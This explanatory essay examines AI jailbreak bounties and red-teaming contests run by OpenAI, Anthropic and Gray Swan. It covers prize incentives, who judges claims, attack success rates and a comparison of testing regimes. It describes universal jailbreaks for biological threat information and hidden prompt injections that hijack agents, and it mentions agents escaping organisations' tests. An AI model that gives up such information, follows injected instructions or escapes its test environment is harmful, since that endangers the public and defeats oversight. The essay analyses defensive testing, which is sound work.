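The rewards for serious jailbreaks rose in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all five of the programme's biology questions with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Both companies choose among applicants and require a confidentiality agreement.

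OpenAI also opened a public bounty in March for other safety problems, such as hijacked agents, but it excludes jailbreaks. Its top reward for security flaws is higher still, at nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

Contests have become more frequent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five rounds of Gray Swan's hidden-attack contest between January and August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike ran a $100,000 challenge in September, and in October Gray Swan launched a larger version of its contest, IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes IPI Black's precautions, which matter more now that agents have escaped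 from other organisations' tests. Participants work in simulated environments, a person must control each agent, and anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour faces a ban.

Another Gray Swan contest, held from 16 to 27 November, covered 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million for 8.5 million conversations, or roughly 12 cents each.

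The public learns much less from the private bounties because of their confidentiality agreements. Unless Anthropic publishes the results of its programme, outsiders can't tell how many people, if any, have won the $35,000.

### What the prizes encourage

A bounty costs the sponsor little when nobody finds anything, but the participants have then worked for free. In the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan paid cash to 161 people, and more than nine in ten participants earned nothing.

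If people took part only for money, a prize would pay for a limited amount of searching, however large the crowd. Suppose a developer offers $25,000 to the first person to succeed, someone is certain to win, and everyone values their time at $50 an hour. If 50 equally able people enter, each has a 2% chance of winning. That chance is worth $500, or ten hours' work, so together they would work 500 hours. If 500 people enter, each person's chance is worth $50, or one hour's work, and the total is still 500 hours.

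Anthropic got far more than that. Its participants worked 3,700 hours for $30,000 in promised prizes, or about $8 an hour. Some presumably enjoyed the puzzle or wanted a reputation. Gray Swan's ten best performers in spring 2025 also won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the UK AI Security Institute. Contests may therefore depend on people's enthusiasm, which a sponsor can't count on when the work becomes tedious.

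Paying per flaw also encourages people to look for flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove. Suppose a bank pays $500 for any prompt that makes its assistant reveal a stranger's balance. A skilled hunter who finds one in two hours earns $250 an hour. Finding out whether the assistant gives women worse advice about loans might take her 200 hours of matched questions, so the bank would have to pay $50,000 to match that rate. It would also have to accept a statistical argument as proof, because no single conversation would show the bias.

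A testing program's rules about proof can exclude dangerous flaws. OpenAI (2026) requires a hijacking attack on an agent to work at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read the same malicious page. Anthropic is less strict in its security bounty, where it asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

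Contests that reward the number of successes also attract duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, but their method would count a copy with one letter changed as new. They also found attack templates that worked on 21 of the 41 tasks. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses. This can mislead developers who train their models on the results. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research that found training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Paying only for the first success avoids some duplication, but then the second person to find a flaw has no reason to report it, even if her version is more serious.

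### Who decides what is valid

Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, as judged by its "sole criteria and discretion". A developer needs some threshold, because people will send in swear words and recipes for fireworks. But the developer saves money and avoids embarrassment whenever it rejects a claim, and the claimant has nobody else to appeal to.

The threshold for success can also hide partial failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. An attack that reached 45% on all eight questions would therefore have no successes, although it might still help someone build a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about Anthropic's first bounty. He thought that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have shown worrying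 gaps.

Anthropic seems to have judged its public challenge fairly. It regraded the entrants who failed only the last question, disclosed that rerunning its scoring program would have changed 0.26% of the results, and paid two people who had missed the advertised prizes. But these concessions were easy to make, and accepting a claim is harder when it is in the news and the product is on sale.

In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic later built the same principle into its severity scale. The principle is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging a claim about its own model.

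Outsiders can side with the developer. The White House produced its own report of a Fable jailbreak, and Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty expert who said the company wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her verdict from The Atlantic that it was just "the model working as intended" for defensive work. The government and an experienced specialist evidently disagreed about whether the same behaviour was a flaw. Gray Swan has government judges decide appeals, which won't end such disagreements but does take the final decision away from the company that would have to admit the failure.

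### What a crowd does well

Few companies could pay staff to make 1.8 million attempts by hand, which gives open public testing an advantage in volume. That advantage is shrinking because developers can automate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, partly because the company found that existing red-teaming methods didn't scale.

Variety is harder to automate. Austin Carson, one of the organisers at DEF CON, argued that people from different backgrounds speak and reason differently, and so try different things. Someone who mixes two languages at home may find a failure that an English-speaking engineer wouldn't think to look for. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Organisers sometimes have to pay for variety, though. SeedAI, another of the organisers, flew 220 students to DEF CON from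 18 American states.

A crowd can also be less varied than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If that continues, public contests may come to depend on largely the same specialists developers already hire.

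One important similarity between crowds and real attackers is that both adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that testing with a fixed set of old attacks reveals little about the threat from people who keep inventing new ones. In the hidden-attack contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so there was no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks, although some later successes were surely variations on earlier ones.

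The conditions were easier than real life in other respects. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the agent's conversation and know which action they had to cause. Anthropic's participants got instant scores, whereas a would-be poisoner has to try a recipe to learn whether it works. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week. But a criminal can take longer than a contest allows, and someone who can make more than $50,000 from a jailbreak has no reason to sell it to OpenAI.

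### What a crowd cannot do

Members of the public can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, which developers sometimes do. The spring 2025 contest included several models before release, and in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered invited participants up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased version of its filters. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Such testing is no longer open and is much like hiring a contractor.

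Participants also lack the deeper access that can reveal a hidden flaw or the cause of a failure, and they can't check the company's practices, such as whether it ignored a warning from its own safety team.

A contest also cannot measure how often a model fails in normal use, because every participant is trying to make it fail. Even the success rate of attacks depends on which attempts are counted. In the hidden-attack contest, participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the success rate was 12.8% of submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts. Neither figure measures how often an office worker's assistant will obey a malicious email, which depends mostly on how many such emails criminals send.

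Contests are better at comparing models, particularly if participants don't know which one they are attacking. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for this reason. Even so, the spring 2025 contest may have made OpenAI's o3 look weaker than it was, because the model was added late, after participants had had time to practise on others.

### Four kinds of testing compared

Outsiders in open tests have roughly the same access as an uninvited critic, but the sponsor usually chooses the targets and the rules, as it does when it hires a contractor. The table describes typical cases.

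| | Internal | Commissioned outside | Uninvited outside | Open public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A better product and a career; some pressure to launch | A fee, reputation or continued access | A story, damages, customers or political advantage | A prize, standing among peers, sometimes a job |
| Access | Potentially everything, including training data and records | Whatever the developer agrees to | The public product; also the weights, if published | Usually the public product with its safeguards on |
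| Timing | From training onwards | Often shortly before release; sometimes for months inside the company | After release | Mostly after release; bounties can run all year |
| Coverage | Deep, but weaker on flaws nobody expected | The agreed scope | Whatever suits the tester's purpose | Many varied attacks on whatever earns a reward |
| Publication | The developer decides | Often allowed, subject to redaction or approval | The tester decides, within the law | Contests often publish totals; private bounties rarely allow disclosure |
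| Power to force a repair | Can stop a launch if managers agree | Little, unless a contract or release depends on the result | Publicity or a lawsuit; a regulator may have legal powers | Little beyond an embarrassing score |
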